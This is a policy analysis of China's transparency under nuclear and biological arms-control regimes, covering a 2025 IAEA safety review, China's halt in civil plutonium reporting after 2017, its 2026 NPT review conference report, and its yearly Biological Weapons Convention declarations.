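IAEA teams also visit China for purposes other than safeguards. At China's request, a team of four IAEA staff members and 20 senior regulators from 17 countries reviewed how China regulates nuclear safety, meaning the prevention of accidents and radiation exposure. The National Nuclear Safety Administration hosted the 12-day review, which ended on 11 July 2025.

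The team's job was to compare Chinese regulation with international safety standards, not to look for missing uranium. It interviewed Chinese regulators and observed their work at seven sites: a nuclear power plant, a research reactor, a fuel cycle facility, a radiation source facility, a waste facility, a transport facility and a hospital. It praised China's use of AI tools in safety oversight. It recommended, among other things, that China clarify how it would protect people in a nuclear emergency and document how it plans its own inspections.

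The press made the visit sound much larger than it was. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA does full-scope review of China's nuclear facilities* (2025) reported that the IAEA had reviewed "all of China's nuclear facilities", along with the country's activities and safety framework. The IAEA's announcement was easy to misread because it described "a full-scope review covering all facilities, activities and exposure situations". That phrase refers to the range of rules under review, and seven visits could not have covered 59 operating reactors. "Full-scope" is also a common name for the comprehensive safeguards that states without nuclear weapons must accept, so a reader could easily conclude that China had opened its whole nuclear industry to inspectors.

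The mission shows that China will let foreign experts examine parts of its nuclear industry when it sets the terms and expects useful advice. The review team saw the invitation as a sign of openness, which is a fair judgment about safety. The team was to send its final report to the Chinese government, which planned to publish it.

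## The civil plutonium reports that stopped after 2017

The IAEA's public lists of safeguarded sites include no Chinese reprocessing plant, so outsiders have relied on China's own figures for how much plutonium such plants separate. China sent these figures to the IAEA from 1998 to 2017 and has sent none since. In the meantime it has built plants that could separate far more plutonium each year than it ever declared.

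### What nine governments agreed to publish

In late 1997, Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States told the IAEA that they would follow common guidelines for managing civil plutonium. The IAEA published their notes and the guidelines as *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998), usually called INFCIRC/549.

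The guidelines cover plutonium in peaceful use that has not been used as reactor fuel. This includes plutonium in storage, in fuel factories, and in fresh mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium. Each government was to publish a yearly figure for these holdings as of 31 December, a yearly estimate of the plutonium in its spent reactor fuel, and an occasional statement of its plans.

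China agreed to publish the first two but not the spent-fuel estimate, an exception that none of the other eight governments made. On inspection, Britain, France and the United States said in their notes that they intended to place all their peaceful plutonium under safeguards, while China and Russia said this only about plutonium they moved out of military programmes.

The form for yearly holdings has separate lines for plutonium stored at reprocessing plants, material in fuel factories, fresh fuel at reactors, and plutonium held elsewhere. Governments round to the nearest 100 kg, and one that holds less than 50 kg need only say so. China could have met the guidelines by writing "less than 50 kg" every year, but it reported its stock to the nearest tenth of a kilogram, which counts in its favour.

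### The figures China filed

The filing dates below come from *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies*, a running list of notes on the IAEA's website. The quantities come from *Countries*, a set of national profiles by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts.

| Figures for the end of | When China sent them | Separated civil plutonium |
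|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2001 | September 2001 and September 2002 | None |
| 2002 | June 2003 | None |
| 2003 to 2007 | The following March or April | None |
| 2008 and 2009 | Together, in December 2010 | None |
| 2010 to 2016 | Between June and September of the following year | 13.8 kg at the end of 2010, 40.9 kg at the end of 2016 |
| 2017 onwards | Not sent | Unknown |

The guidelines set no filing date, so none of these reports was formally late, though China took almost two years to report its figure for the end of 2008. China had fallen behind before and caught up, so anyone who noticed the gap in 2018 or 2019 could reasonably have expected another batch.

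China sent its last note on 18 September 2017, and the text is in the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). China wrote that it was reporting "in accordance with China's commitment under the Guidelines", so it can't easily argue that it never promised anything. But the commitment is political, and Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, overstates it by writing that the nuclear-weapon states are "required" to report.

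On 2 March 2026, the International Panel on Fissile Materials found that China's reports for 2017 to 2024 were still missing. Zhang (2026), in *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant*, urged China in May to resume reporting, and in July Kobayashi described the reports as suspended. By late November, the panel had not reported a Chinese filing on its blog.

The IAEA is sometimes slow to publish, so China could have sent a very recent report that isn't public yet. IPFM's *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* (2025) records that Britain sent its report for 2023 in September 2024 and that the IAEA put it online in June 2025. A delay of that length can't explain eight years of missing reports.

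### What 40.9 kilograms amounts to

China's last declared stock was about five times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kg, but it hardly mattered to a state that already had a military stockpile. IPFM estimates that China's two military reactors made about 3.2 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium before they closed in the 1980s, and that about 360 kg was used in nuclear tests or lost in production. That leaves about 2.9 tonnes, or 70 times the declared civil stock. The estimate could be off by 0.6 tonnes either way, about 15 times the civil stock. It comes from a reconstruction by the researcher Hui Zhang, and IPFM's *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* describes it as significantly higher than the panel's previous figure.

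China's small declared stock did show how badly its pilot reprocessing plant was running. The plant can handle 50 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which Zhang expects to yield about 500 kg of plutonium. The declared stock grew by 27.1 kg in the six years to the end of 2016, an amount the plant could produce in about three weeks at full capacity.

The quality of the plutonium matters as well as the quantity. Fuel stays in an ordinary water-cooled reactor for a long time, so only about half of the resulting plutonium is plutonium-239, the isotope weapon designers want. Some of the rest gives off enough heat to damage warhead components. A government could still try to make a weapon from this "reactor-grade" material, but a government that already has tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium has little reason to.

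### What China was building

The pilot plant reached its full working rate in 2017, according to a conference report that Zhang cites. If so, China's next report would have shown a plutonium stock of as much as 540 kg, 13 times the previous year's. The last report China filed covers 2016, before the stock could have grown that much.

China had already started on much larger plants at Jinta, in Gansu province. It began building the first demonstration reprocessing plant in 2015, the second in late 2019 and the third in 2023. The government has not announced that any of them is running. Zhang infers from Chinese accounts and satellite images of plumes above the site's steam plant that the first one started by mid-2025, perhaps as early as late 2024. Reprocessing needs steam because workers dissolve the spent fuel in hot nitric acid. Plumes are hard to see in warm weather, so the images don't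 show exactly when the plant started.

Zhang assumes that 200 tonnes of spent fuel yields about 2 tonnes of plutonium, or 10 kg per tonne. The table uses that rate for each plant.

| Plant | Spent fuel a year | Plutonium a year | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot plant | 50 t | 0.5 t | Running |
| First demonstration plant | 200 t | 2 t | Probably running |
| Second demonstration plant | 200 t | 2 t | Built, possibly running |
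| Third demonstration plant | 200 t | 2 t | Under construction |
| All four | 650 t | 6.5 t | |

The pilot plant and the first demonstration plant could together separate 2.5 tonnes a year, nearly as much as the whole estimated military stock, though of a lower grade. These figures are upper limits. The pilot plant took most of a decade to run properly, and the new plants may have similar trouble. Kobayashi expects the second demonstration plant to start only by the early 2030s, while Zhang thinks it could start much earlier. The third might also process fuel from fast reactors, in which case the estimate for it would be wrong.

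China's existing stock is just as uncertain. Zhang puts it at 4 to 5 tonnes by 2026, assuming the pilot plant has produced 500 kg every year since 2017. Kobayashi (2025), in *Analyzing China's Plutonium Holdings*, thinks the plant worked properly only from about 2019, and seven years at the full rate would give 3.5 tonnes. Either total is around a hundred times the last declared figure.

China says the plutonium is for its fast reactors. The first of the two at Xiapu began trial operation in 2023 and the second probably in the autumn of 2026, according to Zhang (2026), citing Chinese sources. Each would need about 5.5 tonnes of MOX fuel a year, containing about a tonne of plutonium, so the first demonstration plant alone could supply both.

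But neither reactor seems to be using Chinese plutonium yet. Russia supplies enriched uranium fuel for the first under a seven-year contract, and an industry source told Zhang that the second uses it too. China finished a MOX factory at Jinta by November 2024, but it isn't clear whether the factory is operating. Until it is, China can't use most of the newly separated plutonium as fuel. In the guidelines, each government said it would take into account "the importance of balancing supply and demand".

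The fast reactors could also produce plutonium much better suited to weapons. A blanket of uranium around the core of such a reactor absorbs stray neutrons and partly turns into nearly pure plutonium-239. Each Xiapu reactor could make up to 200 kg of this a year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *China's New Breeder Reactors May Produce More Than Just Watts*. At that rate, the reactors would together take about seven years to match China's present military stock.

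China would first have to reprocess the blankets, and experts disagree about how soon it could. *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, argues that China could put most of the blanket material through plants it already has or is building, because operators can remove it while it is only lightly irradiated. Kobayashi expects China to need considerable time to learn to reprocess fast-reactor fuel, which requires different cutting and dissolving methods. They are partly discussing different material, and the core fuel is much more radioactive than the blanket. The institute has the better argument about the blanket, which matters most for weapons.

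### How the other eight governments have reported

The other eight governments all reported for the end of 2024. The table's data come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' summary, except for China's last figure.

| State | Separated civil plutonium at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 140.9 t in the country, of which 24.1 t is foreign-owned |
| France | 113.7 t in the country, of which 14.45 t is foreign-owned |
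| Russia | 66.1 t |
| United States | 49.4 t |
| Japan | 44.4 t, of which 8.6 t is in Japan |
| Belgium | More than zero but under 50 kg |
| Switzerland | Under 2 kg |
| Germany | None in the country |
| China | No report; 40.9 kg at the end of 2016 |

The American record also has gaps. The United States sent no report for 2023, though its next report gave some of the missing data, including a 2023 total of 49 tonnes, which filled most of the gap. The IAEA list also has no American report for the end of 2019. The report for the end of 2017 arrived only in August 2019, so the United States was also late when China first failed to file in the autumn of 2018.

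Kobayashi is right that China is the only nuclear-weapon state to have stopped reporting altogether. The United States has twice skipped a year and then resumed. Its total also changes slowly, since most of the material is old weapons plutonium that the government has declared surplus, so a reader who assumes last year's number won't be far wrong. China's total is the one most likely to have changed greatly since it was last reported.

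Some smaller holders report incompletely. Germany does not publish the plutonium it owns abroad, which the panel believes is less than a tonne. In an older review, the Institute for Science and International Security noted that Germany and Belgium also left out foreign-owned plutonium on their territory. Belgium has since reported that it has none.

The eight governments' total stock of civil plutonium rose by about 5 tonnes in 2024, including 3 tonnes in France. If China's first two plants work as designed, China's stock would grow almost as fast as France's, but the published world total would not include it.

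### Why China may have stopped

China has given no specific reason for stopping its reports, according to Kobayashi. It has, however, used Japan's reports to criticize Japan's plutonium stockpile. In an April 2026 working paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused Japan of stockpiling "plutonium far beyond civilian needs" and cited Japan's yearly report, including the tonnages held in Britain and France, according to Global Times' *China releases Working Paper on the Issue of Japan's Nuclear Armament*. In October the secretary general of a Chinese arms control association repeated the charge using Japan's newest figures, according to 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*. Japan raised China's missing reports at the NPT review conference, but it has no recent Chinese figures to cite.

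Military use is the explanation that worries foreign governments most. China is enlarging its arsenal and has only a few tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, so a new source would be useful. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who works on nuclear policy, told IEEE Spectrum he believed one purpose of the Xiapu reactors was to make weapons plutonium. Ford and his co-author Thomas Countryman, who ran the State Department's non-proliferation bureau under Trump and Obama respectively, were more cautious in *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile* (2021). They saw "no evidence that China intends to divert" the plutonium but worried that it could change its mind.

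China's warhead count rose while estimates of its military plutonium stayed at 2.9 tonnes, but this does not support the claim that China diverted civil plutonium. The panel subtracts only what China used in tests or lost in production, so plutonium moved from a store into a warhead is still in the total. Kobayashi finds the unchanged estimates puzzling and lists diversion of civil material as one possible explanation, along with out-of-date figures and errors in the estimates.

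China would also have to break promises to use some of the material in weapons. Russia has imposed peaceful-use conditions on at least the first Xiapu reactor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Those conditions are one reason to doubt the American claim that Russian fuel is feeding China's weapons programme. Rust's *Is Russia Helping China Expand Its Nuclear Weapons Program?* calls that claim misleading. China has its own production line for enriched uranium fuel as well as the MOX factory, and might use domestic fuel for later reloads. That would weaken Russia's control, although conditions attached to Russian technology could still apply.

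China also did not need to stop reporting in order to make weapons. The guidelines apply only to plutonium in peaceful activities, so China could have declared its civil plutonium and left out whatever it assigned to the military. Stopping the reports attracts more suspicion than that would have, but it spares China from declaring tonnes of plutonium as civil and then having to explain why some was gone.

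**Secrecy** fits the dates equally well. From 2017, foreigners could have calculated the pilot plant's output by comparing each year's figure with the last, so China may have stopped reporting to hide it. The plant stands inside a former weapons complex and belongs to the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation, which says little about its projects. But France and Russia also reprocess fuel and have weapons programmes to protect, and they publish their totals every year.

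China also avoids commitments on weapons material. It is believed to have stopped making plutonium for weapons by about 1990 but has never said so officially. It has refused to adopt a moratorium on production and, according to Ford, worked with Pakistan to block talks on a treaty to ban it. A government that wants to keep its options open on military plutonium may not want to publish a yearly count of its civil plutonium, even if it has no present plan to use that plutonium for weapons.

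Bureaucratic failure could explain a missing year or two, since officials had let reports pile up before and a form that nobody checks is easy to forget. But after eight years and repeated foreign requests, somebody in Beijing must have decided to leave the reports unfiled, whatever caused the first omission.

China may have stopped reporting in response to American pressure, since relations worsened sharply in 2018, when the two countries began their tariff war. But China has not presented the lapse as a protest, and a protest works only if the other side knows about it. China also kept sending its chemical declarations to The Hague in those years.

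The timing makes a simple oversight unlikely and suggests that China did not want to publish a fast-growing number. It doesn't show whether the motive was ordinary secrecy or a wish to keep a military option, and the two may well have been inseparable. Satellite images don't help much, since steam over Jinta shows that a plant is active but not where its plutonium goes. Shipments of blanket material from Xiapu to Gansu would be better evidence, especially if China had no civil use for the plutonium.

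Even a resumed report would leave gaps. Plutonium is no longer reported once a reactor starts burning it, so a fall of a tonne could mean it was loaded as fuel or diverted. China never agreed to report plutonium in spent fuel, so blanket plutonium would appear only after a plant had separated it. But outsiders could compare the yearly change in the stock with how much the plants should be producing and the reactors using. While both reactors run on uranium, a demonstration plant working at full rate should add about 2 tonnes a year. If China reported an increase of half a tonne, it would have to explain whether the plant was working badly or the rest had gone elsewhere.

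## China's reports to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences

China has stopped publishing its civil plutonium figures, but it still reports on its nuclear policy to the other members of the NPT. The members review the treaty at a conference about every five years. For the 2026 conference, China filed a report of more than 80 numbered paragraphs, explaining when China would use nuclear weapons, who would give the order and how it supports the ban on nuclear tests. The report does not give the number of nuclear weapons China has.

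### What the 2010 action plan asked for

The NPT obliges the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but no inspectorate checks whether they do. According to Hartwell's *Reporting Practices in the NPT* (2026), the states' reports are the main substitute. Hartwell holds up Britain's reports as an example, but he works for BASIC, a British think tank, and the British government paid for the project behind his study.

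The 2000 review conference encouraged "regular reports" from every member without settling what they should contain. In 2008 Japan proposed that the nuclear-weapon states report on their warheads, missiles, dismantling work and production of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that make a bomb explode. The 2010 conference adopted a 64-point action plan that stopped short of this. Three of its points deal with reporting:

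- Action 5 called on the nuclear-weapon states to report in 2014 on their steps towards disarmament. In the text that Australia's foreign ministry reproduces as DFAT's *2010 npt review conference 64 point action plan*, these steps include lowering the risk of accidental use and increasing transparency.
- Action 20 asked every member to report regularly.
- Action 21 encouraged the nuclear-weapon states to agree on a standard form and on how often to fill it in.

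Action 21 is weakly worded. According to UNODA's *Repository of information provided by nuclear-weapon States*, it covers information that the five nuclear-weapon states give "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security". A state can therefore leave out its warhead total without breaching the plan if it considers the number too sensitive to publish.

The five agreed on a common framework in 2013, with France leading the drafting. It has a chapter for each of the treaty's three aims (disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy) and room for other measures. The disarmament chapter has headings for doctrine, weapons and arms control, transparency, and related issues, but none of them requires a number. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of states that includes Japan and Australia, had already drafted a stricter form with entries for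 warheads, missiles, dismantling and fissile material, but the five did not adopt it.

China's contribution in those years was to lead a working group on nuclear vocabulary. The group produced a glossary of 227 terms, which the five nuclear-weapon states presented at the 2015 review conference.

It is debatable whether the framework counts as the standard form that Action 21 requested. The UK government's *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* (2026) treats it as one. UNODA still promises on its repository page to post information "once action is taken" under Action 21, but the page is undated and may be out of date.

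### What China reported in April 2026

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the report on 21 April 2026, six days before the conference opened. Britain had circulated a draft of its own report 13 months earlier and invited comments, and France (2025) had filed a 38-page report the same month. There was no deadline, but delegates had little time to read China's report and no chance to influence it.

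China states its nuclear doctrine clearly. It promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and is the only one of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states to do so. It also promises never to use or threaten to use them against states that have none. It says it keeps its force at the minimum level its security requires and has never stationed nuclear weapons abroad.

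The report is vaguer about alert levels. Chinese nuclear forces keep "a moderate level of alert" in normal times, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, raises it when the country faces a nuclear threat. China does not define "moderate" or disclose whether its missiles carry warheads in peacetime. By comparison, the UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) states that Britain's submarines are at several days' notice to fire.

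The vagueness also affects the no-first-use promise. China is improving its early warning and its capacity for rapid response, which could let it launch while enemy missiles were still in the air. It promises a counterstrike if it "suffers a nuclear attack", without making clear whether that means after the first explosion or after the first radar warning. If China launched on a false alarm, it would break the promise unintentionally.

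The report also names five long-range missiles that China showed at a parade in September 2025, one launched from the air, one from submarines and three from land. It doesn't give the number of each missile China has or how many warheads they carry. China also describes taking diplomats from nearly 20 countries to the 816 plant in Chongqing in March 2026. The plant is an underground complex for making weapons plutonium, which China abandoned when construction was 85% complete. China presents the visit as evidence of restraint, but it stopped work there in the 1980s, so the diplomats learned little about its present arsenal.

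China is much more specific about the network that monitors nuclear tests, which operates even though the test-ban treaty is not in force. China undertook to build 11 stations and a laboratory for it, and has finished all but one station planned for Beijing, which still has no site. By the end of 2025 the treaty's preparatory organisation had certified six of the stations. Three sample the air for radioactive particles, two record seismic waves, and one at Kunming, certified in August 2025, detects very low-frequency sound. Certification of two more seismic stations, at Xi'an and Shanghai, began that October. In 2020 the US State Department accused China of frequently blocking data from its stations. The organisation answered that data from the five stations then certified had flowed without interruption since August 2019, after a break that began in 2018, so the complaint had some basis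 but was out of date. At the 2026 conference, American officials repeated their allegation that China had conducted a secret test in 2020. China maintains in its report that it has done nothing contrary to the treaty. Its disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, told the conference that China honours its testing moratorium, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

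China's claim to have carried out the fewest tests of the five nuclear-weapon states is slightly overstated, since the usual tallies put China and Britain at 45 each. China also repeats that it has offered 30 facilities for safeguards but doesn't mention how few of them the IAEA inspects.

The report has no figures for warheads, missiles, launchers, dismantled weapons or fissile material, and its chapters on disarmament and non-proliferation don't mention plutonium. China gives precise figures on other subjects, reporting that it irradiates 1.73 million tonnes of food and farm products a year and donated nuclear security equipment worth €490,000 to an IAEA training centre.

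China supports a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons, but insists on negotiating it in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Conference decides by consensus, so a single member can block the talks, which have been stuck for decades. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), an annual scorecard of nuclear policies, notes that China voted against a UN resolution on such a treaty.

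None of this violates the 2010 plan, so China's report isn't incomplete in the way a chemical declaration that omitted a plant would be.

### Estimates of China's arsenal

Outsiders have to estimate the warhead numbers that China leaves out. The Hiroshima report put China's arsenal at 410 warheads. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *China* gives 500 for the start of 2024. *Update to the 2023 report of the Scientific Advisory Group* (2025), by scientists who advise members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons (TPNW), gives about 600 for the start of 2025, using data from the Federation of American Scientists. The Pentagon estimated more than 600 by the middle of 2024, about 100 more than a year before.

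The Pentagon has secret intelligence and the federation relies on public sources, so their rough agreement is reassuring. Neither can count warheads in Chinese storage sites. China is building three new fields of missile silos, but only some silos seem to hold missiles, and outsiders can't tell from a silo how many warheads its missile carries. *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit*, from the Arms Control Association, estimates that China has 550 strategic launchers, including the empty silos, and that the United States and Russia have just under 800 each.

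China's military plutonium stock, estimated at 2.9 tonnes, provides a rough check on its warhead numbers. By a common rule of thumb, a warhead needs about 4 kg, so the stock would be enough for about 725 warheads. At 100 new warheads a year, China would have used it up during 2026. The calculation is crude because warhead designs differ and the plutonium estimate is uncertain.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with China's claim that it has never competed with other countries over the size of its arsenal. An increase of about 100 warheads a year is faster than the recent growth estimated for any of the other four nuclear-weapon states. China's argument that its force is "nowhere near" the American or Russian one is better supported. The United States declared 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, about six times the estimate for China.

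### China's argument for secrecy

China argues that the five nuclear-weapon states can reasonably disclose different things because their forces, their doctrines and the threats they face differ. It says transparency should be voluntary and gradual, and should increase trust. It also says publishing sensitive information could help others build weapons and could "undermine strategic stability". China calls its promise not to use nuclear weapons first "the most practical measure of transparency".

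There is a real strategic argument for keeping the size of a small arsenal secret. A country with few warheads has to worry that an enemy could destroy all of them in a surprise attack, and an enemy that doesn't know how many there are can't be sure it has destroyed them all. A country with thousands of warheads gives up much less by publishing its total. The argument was stronger when China had a couple of hundred warheads than it is now that China has 600.

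Britain is a counterexample, since it has the smallest stockpile of the five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty and still publishes a ceiling of 260 warheads. China could reply that Britain hides its weapons on submarines, while satellites can photograph Chinese silos, but a national total doesn't tell an attacker where any weapon is. Protecting mobile missiles from attack is a good reason to keep their positions secret but a much weaker reason to withhold the total, especially when foreign analysts publish an estimate every year.

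China's claim that no-first-use is itself a form of transparency is harder to judge. How a government plans to use its weapons matters as much as how many it has, and a published total wouldn't tell China's neighbours whether it would strike first. China is open about its intentions but vague about its forces. Britain takes the opposite approach, publishing a ceiling on its warheads but keeping "deliberate ambiguity" about when and how it would use them, which it considers compatible with transparency.

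Chinese leaders could quickly abandon the promise, and nobody could check beforehand whether they meant to. Foreigners could at least compare a warhead total with satellite images and plutonium estimates. China could make its promise more convincing by disclosing facts that fit it, such as that it stores warheads apart from missiles or would need several hours to launch. The report includes none of these facts.

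### The five states side by side

Hartwell compared the disarmament chapters of the reports the five nuclear-weapon states filed for the 2022 review conference and found that they shared a structure but differed greatly in substance. The table uses his findings for the United States, France and Russia. The British entries are mostly from the 2025 draft, and the Chinese ones from the 2026 report.

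| State | Doctrine | Warheads and deployed forces | Dismantlement | Fissile material for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2022) | Deterrence, with details of posture and alert practices | Stockpile total; treaty ceilings for deployed forces | Running totals | Quantities held and declared surplus |
| Britain (2025) | Use only in extreme self-defence; vague on when and how | Ceiling of 260; four submarines, at least one always at sea | Past reductions, no figures (2022) | Production stopped in 1995; total declared in 1998 |
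| France (2022) | Defensive deterrence, with a possible single warning strike | Upper limit on the stockpile | Past reductions, few figures | Production stopped; plants dismantled |
| Russia (2022) | Detailed conditions for use | No national total; treaty ceilings | Only through past treaties | Production stopped; some weapons uranium diluted into reactor fuel |
| China (2026) | No first use | No figures | Not mentioned | No figures; no declared halt |

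China discloses the least about its weapons, though Russia also gave no total. For years, however, the New START treaty obliged Russia to exchange data with the United States on its deployed long-range weapons. The last exchange covered September 2022, Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. China has never been party to such an agreement, so no data exchange of this kind has ever backed up its NPT reports.

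The United States and Britain have also become less open. In March 2021 Britain raised its stockpile ceiling by more than 40% and announced that it would stop publishing how many warheads it keeps operational (Reif and Bugos, 2021, *UK to Increase Cap on Nuclear Warhead Stockpile*). It had previously pledged to have no more than 120 operational warheads and no more than eight operational missiles on each submarine, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Britain justified dropping the limits on warheads by citing a worsening security environment, which is very close to China's position that transparency depends on circumstances.

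The United States publishes its stockpile total irregularly. It released the September 2023 figure in July 2024, after a gap of almost three years. In May 2026 the United States (2026) told the review conference that it had been open about its stockpile "as recently as September 2023", which implies that it had published nothing newer. It also stopped publishing totals of its deployed strategic weapons after the figures for March 2023. It has less disarmament to report too, having dismantled 69 warheads in 2023, compared with an average of more than 1,000 a year in the 1990s, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026).

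Chinese diplomats can fairly cite these cutbacks in disclosure when other countries criticize China's lack of openness. But the United States and Britain had published figures before they cut back, while China has never published a warhead total.

### What other governments want from the reports

Complaints about the reports usually concern all five nuclear-weapon states. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six countries that includes Ireland, Brazil and South Africa, has called the five states' reports "inconsistent and patchy". It wants benchmarks so that readers can measure each report against a starting point.

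The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) is the most detailed recent proposal for reporting. The initiative's 12 member states want the five nuclear-weapon states to report at least twice between review conferences, using a standard form that covers each action in the 2010 plan. The reports would include the number, type and status of warheads, the number of missiles and other delivery vehicles, the weapons dismantled, and the fissile material produced for weapons. The member states also want meetings where other governments can question the five about their reports.

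Even this proposal asks for numbers "without prejudice to national security", the same qualification that China relies on. The group isn't neutral either, since its members Germany, the Netherlands and Türkiye host American nuclear bombs. At a preparatory meeting in 2025, some countries suggested that allies hosting these bombs should report more about their role. The United States objected that this would create a third category of treaty member.

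The Hiroshima report ranks China as the least transparent of the five nuclear-weapon states about its nuclear capabilities. It gives China 6.3 points out of 109 for disarmament, though that score also covers matters such as modernisation and votes at the UN. Britain complains in its draft about a lack of transparency from "some other nuclear-weapon States" without naming them.

Hartwell doubts that the five nuclear-weapon states will agree to disclose much more, so he suggests smaller changes. In 2025 France handed out a document matching each action in the 2010 plan to the relevant part of its report, and Britain added a similar annex to its 2026 report. China could do the same without revealing anything new. This would be mildly embarrassing, because it would show that China's report has nothing to match the actions on transparency and on cutting stockpiles, but it would also show where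 China had done what the plan asked.

### The 2026 conference

The review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without a final document, the third in a row to fail. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the last draft forward for adoption. The United States insisted on a sentence declaring that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran rejected it. The conference failed mainly because of this dispute, and not because of reporting.

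The draft would have scheduled "structured, in-person discussions" of the nuclear-weapon states' reports at the next review conference. This was much less than a standard form, but Chinese officials would have had to take questions about their report. The proposal lapsed with the rest of the document. The United States had already held a voluntary session on its own report on 30 April.

Flatoff and Kimball, who covered the conference for the Arms Control Association's magazine, write that China and the other four nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific obligations from the draft. A requirement for "equal" transparency among the five also disappeared during the negotiations, according to an IDN-InDepthNews (2026) opinion piece critical of the nuclear-armed states.

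The five disagreed openly about where to discuss transparency. On 21 May the United States, Britain and France urged all the nuclear-weapon states to join talks that would promote "mutual transparency". Sun had already dismissed the American proposal for such talks as an attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament away from the country with the largest arsenal. China's objection has some force because its arsenal is smaller than America's, although Russia's total stockpile is usually estimated to be the larger of the Russian and American ones. The objection is also convenient for China, because talks among the five would be the most likely place for others to press it for a warhead total.

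The members will next meet in 2028 to prepare for the review conference due in 2031. Until they agree on something else, the 2010 plan and the 2013 headings apply, and China can satisfy both with another report that contains no warhead numbers.

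## Yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention

China has reported to the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) every year since 1989, while it reports to the other NPT members every few years. The BWC reports cover its high-security laboratories, defence research and vaccine plants. Nobody inspects these places to check the reports, and the United States says that China has never admitted to the biological weapons programme it once had.

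### Why there are no inspectors

The BWC, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, has no inspection system. The Soviet Union would not let foreign inspectors onto its territory, and many negotiators thought germs were such unreliable weapons that a ban without inspections was better than no ban. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

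Biological work is also harder to inspect than chemical or nuclear work. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and notice when some is missing, but bacteria multiply, so a laboratory can grow a large batch from a single vial. It can use the same kind of tank that a vaccine company uses and sterilise it afterwards. A tonnage threshold like the chemical treaty's would therefore be of little use.

In 1986 the members settled for exchanging information through confidence-building measures (CBMs). The measures were meant to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", according to *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office that handles the reports. Experts from 39 states drew up the first forms in the spring of 1987, and the first reports were due that October.

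In 1991 the members added defence research, past programmes and vaccine plants to the yearly reports. In 2011 they dropped Form D, which covered contacts between scientists, and they have not changed the forms since, according to a United Nations transcript of an August 2025 meeting.

| Form | What a state reports | What the form misses |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment | Most work at lower levels of containment |
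| A, part 2 | Its research on defence against biological attack | Research that the state doesn't class as defence |
| B | Outbreaks of disease or poisoning that depart from the normal pattern | Outbreaks that the state considers normal |
| C | Publication of relevant research | Unpublished work |
| E | Laws and regulations | How well the state enforces them |
| F | Any offensive or defensive programme since 1946 | Addresses of the sites |
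| G | Plants that make vaccines for people | Plants that make vaccines for animals |

A state with nothing to add can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" on the cover sheet. Reports cover the previous calendar year and are due by 15 April. UNODA's *How to submit* says states can file at any time if they have to, because a late report is much better than none.

Nobody at the UN assesses the contents of the reports. Until 2006, officials bound each year's reports into one volume, typically more than 1,000 pages long and in a mixture of six languages, and sent it to the members' diplomats. The reports are now online, but the convention's support unit has no mandate to analyse them and no budget to translate them. Five members of the unit and an intern made up the secretariat at the treaty's annual meeting in December 2025.

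Every member can read every report. According to UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures*, each state decides whether to make its own reports public, and most keep theirs private. Between 2017 and 2021, 35 to 40% of reports were public. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, a 2024 Johns Hopkins University study, Shearer, Potter and colleagues counted 104 reports for 2023, of which 31 were public.

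### China's filing record

The support unit's table lists a Chinese report for every year from 1989 to 2021, and the U.S. State Department confirms that China continued to file through 2024. Only ten other states filed every year from 1989 to 2021. France and Japan each missed some years, and India filed 15 reports in the period since 1987.

China joined the treaty in 1984 but, like most members, did not file yearly reports in the first two rounds, in 1987 and 1988. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) gives 1989 as the first year of China's reporting, but another ministry text gives 1988. The dates probably differ because the report China filed in 1989 covered 1988.

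China kept filing reports in years when most members did not. Only 35 states reported in 2003, and 2021 was the first year in which at least half of the members did (92 of 183). The number rose to 113 in 2024, about 60% of the members, according to *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a CBW Events bulletin by the independent analyst Richard Guthrie.

It isn't clear whether China files on time, because the support unit's table gives the year of each report but not the date. The OPCW's public lists do give dates, and they show that China met one chemical deadline a day early. Late reports are common and carry no penalty. Nigeria's report for 2025 arrived on 11 August, almost four months after the deadline, and the unit accepted it.

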